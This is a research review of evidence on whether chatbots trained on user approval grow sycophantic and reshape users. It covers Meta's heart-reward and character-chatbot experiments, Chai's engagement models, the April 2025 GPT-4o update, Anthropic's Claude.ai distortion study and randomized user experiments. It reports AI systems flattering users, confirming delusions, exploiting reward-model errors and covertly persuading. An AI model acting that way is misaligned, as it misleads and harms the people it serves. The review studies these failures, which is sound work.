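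Giving models information about the user had a larger effect and required no further training. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Similar information allowed the model in Williams's experiment to find susceptible users.

All of these explanations work with people as they are.

### Reactions from real users

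Meta has published two accounts of training on real users' behaviour. The more controlled one, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), took its training signal from the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot could attach to replies. About one reply in a thousand received a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would receive a heart, then combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

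The experiment compared three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts per version. Giving the heart reward a small weight increased the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and tripling that weight increased it by 28%. The replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The average helpfulness score fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one.

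The more heavily trained version also learned to say goodbye more often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still writing.

A system that maximized hearts over weeks would have little reason to end conversations early. The chatbot made this mistake as a myopic learner would, by overusing a feature that had accompanied approval in the past. The increase in hearts is also not evidence that anyone's standards had fallen, because the three versions gave different replies.

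The other account, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), describes a loop of release and retraining like the one in the forecast. The team developed 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Conversations with one version supplied material for training the next. The main reward came from paid annotators' judgements of which reply was more engaging. The team used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue chatting only to select examples for supervised fine-tuning.

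In week-long tests against a baseline, seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, by as much as 19.4% among active users. The exception was version 12, which reduced engagement among active users by 2.9%, even though the reward model scored its replies above its predecessor's on 70.7% of prompts from users, an unusually large margin. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, which stood in for human judgement, and so produced replies that scored well but appealed less to people.

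Training optimized only for the next reply, but the tests covered a week, and their results influenced how the team trained later versions. For example, the team switched to a new reinforcement learning algorithm because it produced more engagement. This process is an outer loop with a longer horizon than the training inside it, which Krueger and colleagues had warned could reveal a hidden incentive. The results don't show whether that happened, because random assignment spreads users' habits from earlier versions evenly across both groups.

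## What deployed assistants show

### Companion chatbots tuned for engagement

Chai Research tuned chatbot characters for engagement before Meta did. Its app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) explained how the company used its customers' behaviour as feedback.

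Researchers collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot, and recorded what the user did next. They used this data to train a small reward model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation and whether she would ask the chatbot to try again. The chatbot, which was not trained on this data, then wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the app showed the user the one the reward model scored highest.

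Irvine and colleagues gave new users either the plain chatbot or one of three versions with a reward model, and followed them for 30 days. The figures are changes relative to the plain chatbot.

| What the reward model predicted | Average length of conversation | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
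| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

With other settings, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%. But in this test, the version that lengthened them most did the least to bring people back, so a company that judged by length alone would have chosen the wrong version for its own purposes.

The advantage in returning users grew over the month. A constant difference in daily retention could explain this more simply than the chatbot slowly making people easier to please. If one chatbot kept 95% of its remaining users each day and another kept 96%, the second would have about 1% more users after one day and 37% more after 30, even if nobody's tastes had changed. Irvine and colleagues also describe their result as a slower loss of users.

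"Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users" proposes as future work a "fly-wheel", a feedback loop that would use the latest conversations to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn. Meta later built such a loop for its AI characters.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of sycophancy in a product began on Thursday, April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The release was complete the next day. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later wrote that the update had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

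OpenAI published two explanations for GPT‑4o's sycophancy. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, published on May 2, described several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

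An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. The primary signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points above the frank one. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal 20%, the frank answer scores higher by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. The model then learns to flatter, even though users like flattery only as much as before.

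OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery disappeared. The heart experiment by Han and colleagues at Meta is better evidence that a reward based on users' reactions changes a chatbot's tone, because the researchers varied only the weight of that reward.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. It has since promised to add such tests and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a release.

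In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported that OpenAI had tested a handful of candidate versions of ChatGPT on users. Users preferred the answers from the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going.

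The episode supports links 1 and 2 only if they are about pleasing people rather than changing them. Flattery earned approval, and training made it more common, but OpenAI's account contains no evidence that users had changed. The people who preferred HH had only just started using it, so its advantage most likely came from its answers rather than from a change in them. Many users also complained as soon as the update reached everyone, which would be surprising if using ChatGPT had already led them to enjoy flattery.

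The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. Some users had therefore been talking to a flattering assistant for weeks. If this led them to give more thumbs-ups, their ratings could have made a later version even more flattering. OpenAI has not reported how users rated similar answers before and after those weeks.

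As a remedy, OpenAI said that it would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This should help against flattery that people enjoy at first and later regret. But it also lengthens the horizon, and in the earlier models of Carroll and colleagues, a longer horizon can reward a system for changing people.

### What developers have disclosed since

Developers rarely publish how much weight user feedback has in training. According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company cares more about whether people do what they came to do than about clicks or time spent. It also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are a sensible measure of usefulness, but people also return out of habit or attachment.

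Han and colleagues at Meta chose heart reactions as their training signal partly because hearts were associated with later use of Meta AI. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. This association explains why a company interested in retention might train on a reaction that arrives within seconds, though it does not show that hearts make people stay.

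Hearts can also influence a chatbot without being used to train it. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the heart-predicting model's average score had a 0.95 correlation with the rate at which users actually gave hearts. Han and colleagues so suggested using the score to block releases that would lower it, alongside checks on accuracy, helpfulness and safety. The other checks are needed because the heart-predicting model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

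Nie and colleagues kept thumbs-ups out of direct reinforcement learning for Meta's chatbot characters for two reasons. Users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a useful question and give it only to the final answer. Thumbs-ups, like hearts, also tend to come at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model that predicted them favoured flattery. The team recognised the problem from OpenAI's account of ChatGPT.

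Meta's records also allow a rough check on whether the people who judged its characters had changed. The team trained new reward models as new batches of annotators' judgements arrived. On one type of judgement, a model trained on data up to September 2024 matched 72.5% of the annotators' choices in the September batch, but only 57.5% in the late December batch. The drop is more likely to reflect new issues in the December conversations than a change in what annotators wanted. A model trained on all the data matched 74.2% of the choices in both batches, which would have been difficult if the annotators had reversed their standards, unless the model could distinguish conversations from the two periods. The annotators were trained workers with stable guidelines, so ordinary users might have changed more.

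### Beliefs, values and actions on Claude.ai

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud looked for effects on users in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Sharma, who led the work, had also led the 2023 study of sycophancy in five assistants.

They looked for three kinds of distortion:

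- *Reality distortion* affects beliefs. For example, a user suspects that relatives are spying on him, and the assistant confirms it.
- *Value judgement distortion* affects a person's sense of what is right or important. A user might let the assistant decide whether her partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion* affects what people do. A user might send a message that the assistant wrote for him and that does not express what he cares about.

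The researchers could usually measure only the *potential* for such harm. They compare it to a visit to a doctor, who knows more than the patient and controls access to medicines. The doctor could lead the patient astray, but most doctors don't. The researchers counted harm as *actual* only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message.

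A small Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe". In a validation test, over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be more than one level off only for severe cases.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot that had 100 million daily conversations. Severe potential for action distortion and value judgement distortion was rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. The researchers found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, actual action distortion in 0.018% and no actual value judgement distortion. They think these figures are probably too low, because people who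 regret following advice may never return to tell the assistant.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, the highest rate of any topic. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

The most common route to reality distortion was sycophantic validation, in which a user made a claim and asked for confirmation, Claude gave it emphatically, and the user built a larger claim on it. Claude seldom invented a falsehood outright. In most of the groups of conversations the researchers examined, the potential for distortion grew as the conversation went on.

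This resembles reshaping more closely than anything in the GPT-4o episode, but the researchers saw only single conversations. Someone who arrives with an elaborate theory and reveals it gradually can leave much the same transcript as someone who develops the theory while talking. The researchers also couldn't see whether the person still believed the theory a week later.

### More risk over a year, and what may explain it

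Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps these longer than others. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The rise followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May, but it continued gradually over several months, so the new models probably don't explain all of it. People also rated more conversations about risky subjects such as relationships, but the potential for distortion rose within those subjects as well. Signs that users were vulnerable became more common, perhaps because people had grown more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles, or because more vulnerable people had started to leave ratings. Better models could also have produced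 part of the trend by making fewer simple mistakes. With fewer complaints about failed tasks, personal conversations would make up a larger share of the rated ones.

If users have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, then they have changed, and Claude may have caused the change. The other explanations don't require users to have changed. The researchers didn't follow the same people over time, so they can't distinguish between these explanations, and they don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

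### Approval before and after regret

The same ratings provide some of the most direct evidence on whether users rate distorting conversations more highly. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average rated conversation. The share was well below average when there were signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted value judgement or taken a distorted action, but above average when there were signs that a user had come to believe something false.

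The result for false beliefs may be weaker evidence for links 3 and 4 than it first appears. Claude changed what people believed and they approved, but the ratings cover whole conversations, and many of these users had asked for validation from the start. They may have approved because Claude's sycophantic agreement pleased them, and would perhaps have approved just as much if their beliefs had stayed the same. For link 4 to hold, the new belief would have to make the next conversation easier to rate highly.

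The low ratings for distorted values and actions suggest that an assistant can lose people's approval once they notice it has harmed them. However, the researchers identified many of these cases by looking for expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. So the contrast in ratings may depend more on whether users recognised the harm than on the kind of harm. A company that asks for ratings immediately after each answer will mostly receive them before users feel any regret.

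Whether this approval affects a model depends on how the developer uses it. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model of the kind Anthropic uses in training, which favours helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out an answer that would distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. The researchers then checked whether the reward model picked distorting answers more often when it chose the best from larger sets.

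The reward model made little difference in either direction. It sometimes favored an answer with potential for distortion, but not as clearly as users' ratings seemed to, and it did not protect against such answers either. For comparison, the researchers simulated an ideal reward model that always chose a safe answer if one was available. The test can't rule out a small effect, because a noisy automatic grader decided which answers counted as distorting and the artificial conversations were unlike normal use.

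Later work at Anthropic suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy without waiting for users to want less of it. Anthropic sampled a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and studied those in which people asked for personal guidance. It reported sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). After Anthropic added new training data on guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and the rate fell in other subjects too.

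### Reports of delusions

Individual cases are the most alarming evidence that assistants change people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation. It told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. Such conversations lasted hours for some people and weeks or months for others.

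Sharma and colleagues found similar cases on Claude.ai. Some users came to believe that people were conspiring against them, then ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators, and most went on believing. Journalists tend to hear about cases that end in disaster or recovery, while the Claude.ai sample also included people who had complained to nobody.

A detailed record can be good evidence about one person. If the recruiter had no such idea before ChatGPT suggested it, and held it for weeks, the chatbot probably changed his beliefs in the sense of link 3. But individual cases can't show how often this happens or how many of these people would have become ill anyway. Delusions existed long before chatbots, and someone who is developing one may now talk to ChatGPT about it, as he might once have written letters.

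After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. The estimate doesn't show how many of them, if any, became ill because of ChatGPT. Finding that out would require a comparison with similar people who don't use chatbots.

Even if ChatGPT caused every reported crisis, link 2 would also require that training favoured the behaviour because changed users gave more approval or came back more often. Tests like the one that HH won could hardly have detected the effect of so small a group. If delusions affected 0.07% of users and made them return every day instead of every other day, the overall rate of daily return would rise by only 0.035 percentage points. Flattery that appealed slightly to everyone else would affect the result far more. Training on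 individual ratings could still have favoured the behaviour, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, but nobody has shown that this happened at OpenAI.

### Users who wanted the old model back

GPT-5's responses were less validating than GPT-4o's and challenged delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and felt that they had lost a friend. Their protests had once led OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available, but in January 2026 the company announced that it would withdraw the model on February 13. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose GPT-4o every day, and that many of them were protesting.

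Months with GPT-4o may have changed what these people wanted from an assistant, or they may have wanted a warm and agreeable companion all along and stayed with the model that suited them. In either case, the last 0.1% of a model's users are bound to include its greatest admirers. If GPT-4o did change them, the result only partly matches the forecast, because they became easy for OpenAI to please with that model but harder to please with its successors.

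Users' preferences still reached OpenAI, though not necessarily through its reward models. In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT could be more like a friend again. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the same month, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

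## Experiments on people who use sycophantic assistants

Researchers can test whether agreeable chatbots change people or merely attract those who already like agreement by randomly assigning who talks to one. Several teams ran such experiments in 2025 and 2026. They tested link 3, whether people change, more thoroughly than link 4, whether changed people are easier to please.

### Advice about a quarrel

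Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed the narrator's behaviour or sided with the Reddit users. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they asked for ambiguous conflicts so that people's beliefs could change, and for fairly minor ones to limit distress.

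Afterwards, participants rated how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The figures are differences in these ratings, on a 7-point scale, between the sycophantic and disapproving versions.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, supposed author varied | +1.53 | −1.03 |
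| Participant's own conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply made a significant difference to these judgements. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those given sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the other group.

These are large effects for such brief exposure, but the experiments had no neutral group. Some of the gap may come from the disapproving replies, which could have made people more apologetic than they would have been without advice. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval.

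In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral chatbot. They had 1,099 people discuss conflicts with either that chatbot or a sycophantic version. After one conversation, the sycophantic version had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blame differs from willingness to apologise, so these results don't contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, but they suggest that disapproval accounts for part of the gap in that study.

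Cheng and colleagues also questioned participants straight after the advice. The experiments can therefore show that people became surer they were right about one quarrel, but not whether they still thought so a month later.

### Three weeks of agreement

The same paper by Ibrahim and colleagues reports five main studies with 3,075 participants in total, including a longer trial. In that trial, the researchers assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which agreement might do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o, and a second step removed any remaining validating language from the neutral one's replies.

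The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. At a d of 0.2, the average member of the higher-scoring group would score above about 58% of the other group.

| Outcome | Result for the sycophantic group |
|---|---|
| Preference for friends and family over the chatbot as a source of advice | Weaker by 0.37 points out of 7 (d = 0.19) |
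| Satisfaction with real social interactions | Lower, 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (d = 0.20) |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference (d = −0.03) |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference (d = −0.08) |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference (d = 0.01) |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference (d = 0.06) |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | No significant difference (d = 0.11) |

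Before the trial, the researchers named four primary outcomes: advice-seeking, feeling understood by other people, humility and self-regard. Only advice-seeking changed significantly. They had also planned to measure social satisfaction, but only as an exploratory outcome, so that result is more in need of replication than the others.

The shift in advice-seeking is also ambiguous. It appeared early in the trial and persisted, and the question was about the particular chatbot each person had used. People may prefer a more pleasant chatbot from the first week without any change in their tastes.

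Lower satisfaction with other people is better evidence for link 3, because it concerns life outside the chat. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that feeling easily understood by a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by their chatbot. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for much of the fall in satisfaction.

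A separate study of 592 people fits this explanation. After one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, people expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26).

But the difference in satisfaction could also mean that neutral conversations slightly improved people's social lives. The group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, so it can't be used as a comparison for the weekly measures. The researchers also did not follow people after the trial, so it is unclear whether the effect outlasted the conversations.

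### How agreement can mislead a rational person

An assistant can make people surer of a false belief without exploiting vanity or wishful thinking. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how, using a model of a user who reasons correctly from the evidence she sees but is wrong about where it comes from.

Let d₀ be what she has seen so far and p(h | d₀) her confidence in each hypothesis h. She picks one hypothesis, h\*, with a probability equal to her confidence in it, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would ignore h\* and show her an example from the real world. A sycophantic one shows her an example d₁ of the kind she would expect if h\* were true. She takes it for an ordinary example and applies Bayes' rule:

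p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ_h′ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀).

Her average confidence after the exchange depends on how likely the chatbot is to show each example. That probability is Σ_h\* p(d₁ | h\*) p(h\* | d₀), which equals the denominator, so the two cancel. This leaves p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀), summed over all possible examples. The probabilities of the examples under h add up to 1, so her average confidence after the exchange is p(h | d₀), the same as before it.

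Suppose a user is trying to find the rule behind 2-4-6. She is 60% confident that it is "consecutive even numbers" and 40% confident that it is "any even numbers", the correct rule. All examples would be consecutive under the first rule, compared with only 10% under the second.

If she proposes the consecutive rule, a sycophantic chatbot shows her 8-10-12. Her confidence in the wrong rule rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1), or about 94%. Another such example takes it above 99%. If she proposes the correct rule, she will probably see scattered numbers and discard the wrong one. Of 100 users like her, about 60 would eventually become almost certain of the wrong rule and 40 of the right one, the same odds they started with. An unbiased chatbot would show scattered numbers 90% of the time whatever rule a user proposed, so nearly all 100 would soon find the right one.

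The argument depends on the user not realising that her guess determines the examples. If she knew, she would give them no weight. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a related model in which the user returns each time with a bolder version of her hunch and the chatbot validates that too.

Batista and Griffiths used the same puzzle to test their model on 557 people. Over three rounds, participants saw three numbers, proposed a rule and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.1, supplied the next numbers.

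| How the chatbot chose numbers | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing numbers | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot misled people about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses. Most people who saw random numbers didn't find the answer either, but they knew they hadn't found it. The difference in how often people found the answer with confirming and contradicting examples was not statistically significant, so the strongest evidence is the contrast with random numbers.

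In a fifth version, the chatbot praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions on which numbers to show. Of the participants who used it, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. This suggests the harm came from the choice of examples and not from praise.

The experiment doesn't show why the ordinary chatbot chose confirming examples. Batista and Griffiths mention training on approval as one possible reason, but the chatbot may also have treated a stated guess as a request for verification. Guesses in a five-minute number game also differ from beliefs about one's marriage or government, which people hold more firmly and for which they have other sources of evidence.

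### What changes beliefs and what people enjoy

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) also separated selective evidence from flattery in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. They ran three experiments on four political topics, with 3,285 people and four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. People who talked to sycophantic chatbots also became more likely to consider themselves better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues did not find this effect over three weeks.

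Rathje and colleagues traced the two main effects of sycophancy to different causes. One-sided facts made people's views more extreme and certain, while validation made people enjoy the conversation. People also thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, so they were unlikely to correct for the one-sidedness.

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, found a similar division in spoken conversations. They asked 616 people in the UK to rate on an 11-point scale whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most participants then talked to GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model took that position and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it took the opposite one. The model moved people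 0.37 points towards "not far enough" even when it had no assigned position.

Another AI model judged the model's behavior sycophantic in about nine conversations out of ten. Sycophancy had no measurable association with how far opinions moved, but it was strongly associated with good feelings and a sense that the model agreed with the user. The researchers did not assign sycophancy at random, and they could have missed an effect because so few conversations lacked it. Still, the pattern agrees with the results of Rathje and colleagues.

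Evidence also matters most when chatbots argue against conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model that offered relevant facts, without being told to persuade, reduced belief by 11.6 points. This was not detectably less than the reduction from a model told to persuade. Only a version told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments did clearly worse.

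This division matters for link 2 because it suggests that training on approval would favour validation rather than the facts that change people's minds. The assistant may still pick one-sided facts to agree convincingly, as Beth Barnes predicted in 2021, and so entrench the user's opinion as a by-product.

### Persuasion towards a view that someone else chose

Chatbots can also argue for a view that the user doesn't hold. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

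Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a two-answer question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the political danger of chatbots, because in ordinary life nobody has to sit through a chatbot's argument.

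A chatbot that argues directly can cause fairly durable changes in belief. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. The eight-week experiment casts doubt on gradual influence that users don't notice, which is the kind that a long-horizon learner in the early forecasts would need. But the chatbot in the eight-week experiment could argue only when the policy came up, so users may have had little exposure to its arguments. The experiment also measured an economic opinion, which is different from a taste for flattery.

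The small effect is even weaker evidence on whether sycophancy entrenches people, because persuasion pushes everyone in the same direction, while reinforcement pushes people further toward the side they already favor. Suppose half of a group rate a policy at +2 and half at −2. A chatbot that argues for the policy might move everyone up by 0.5, which would raise the average from 0 to 0.5. A sycophantic chatbot might move the supporters to +2.5 and the opponents to −2.5. The average would stay at 0, so researchers who looked only at the average would miss that everyone had moved by 0.5.

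People also respond differently to persuasion and reinforcement. Users may disapprove of a chatbot that contradicts them, so training on approval does little to encourage contradiction. But many users seek out agreement, so the argument by Velez and colleagues that people can avoid persuasion doesn't apply to reinforcement.

Yet political views may be harder to strengthen than to weaken, since people have usually heard the arguments for their own side. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment that used GPT-4 to try to strengthen or weaken the political views of 1,968 people. It made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could make them more confident.

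This conflicts with the results of Rathje and colleagues, and with a study of US voters. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*, voters who talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that favoured their own presidential candidate came to support that candidate more strongly. The experiments used different issues and instructions, either of which might explain the disagreement. It is still unclear whether a chatbot's agreement reliably strengthens political opinions.

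### Whether changed people are easier to please

People approve of sycophantic answers. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated them about 9 to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones. When participants discussed real conflicts, they were also 13% more likely to say they would return to the sycophantic chatbot, and they trusted it more. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with a third expected by chance. They chose it mainly because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to, not because its advice was more useful.

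These people had exchanged only a few messages with each chatbot, so they probably already had this preference. Cheng and colleagues compared ratings of different answers. Both results are evidence that sycophancy pleases people, but neither tests link 4.

People don't like every form of sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people read conversations between chatbots and other users. They thought well of chatbots that seemed excited to talk, but poorly of those that flattered excessively or seemed eager to please. They had mixed reactions to uncritical agreement. People may notice flattery more easily when it's aimed at someone else.

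*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer to link 4. In the experiment, language models argued for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Both kinds of argument changed people's beliefs. Those who heard arguments for the theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI generally.

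These people were unsure at the start, so the model was not simply confirming what they thought. Greater trust in AI could also make them judge later answers more generously. However, the two groups had different conversations, and people may have rated the conspiratorial conversation higher because it was more interesting. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could reverse the new beliefs, but they did not test whether the added trust lasted after the correction.

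The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues provides the best available hint about link 4. People felt increasingly understood by their chatbot, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. The researchers cleared the chat history after every conversation and did not retrain the model, so any change must have come from the users or from what they chose to discuss.

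Ratings of feeling understood may have risen because people became easier to satisfy, or because they learned to explain themselves better to a chatbot. People who felt misunderstood may also have dropped out, since about 16% of those with a chatbot did not finish all the conversations. More importantly, no other rating that people gave after each conversation rose over the three weeks, including how helpful they found it and whether they felt better afterward. A thumbs-up is probably closer to a rating of helpfulness than to a feeling of being understood, so the trial offers little sign that a chatbot's agreement made people more generous raters.

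### An experiment that would close the loop

None of these studies tests the full sequence in the forecast, in which users change, the changed users give higher rewards, and the model is retrained on those rewards. Cheng and colleagues argue that users' approval could feed such a loop, but they did not train a model on that approval. Williams and colleagues retrained models on approval, but it came from simulated users. Meta retrained its chatbots on real people's responses but did not test whether those people had changed.

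An experiment could join these parts in four steps:

1. Volunteers rate a fixed set of answers to other people's questions. Some of the answers agree with a mistaken user and others correct the mistake.
2. Researchers randomly assign the volunteers to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one or none, for several months.
3. A few weeks after the volunteers stop using the assistants, they rate the same answers again. If approval of the agreeable answers has risen more in the sycophantic group than in the others, the change has made those people easier to please.
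4. Researchers train a separate reward model on each group's ratings and use each to train a copy of the same language model. If the copy trained on the sycophantic group's ratings agrees more often, the changed users have changed the assistant.

The last step matters because training can magnify a small change in ratings. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeable answer at first and 65% afterwards. Take a model that starts out agreeing with the user half the time, and train it at five times unit strength. Under the idealised formula from Shapira and colleagues, it would agree 88% of the time if trained on the old ratings and 96% if trained on the new ones, so the share of answers that correct the user would fall from 12% to 4%.

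To test link 2 as well, researchers would have to repeat the cycle over several generations in two versions. In one, each assistant would train on ratings from the people it had been talking to. In the other, it would train on ratings from people who had used a different assistant, much as Krueger and colleagues rotated their learners among environments. If behaviour that changes people became more common only in the first version, the likely cause would be that behaviour's effect on the raters.

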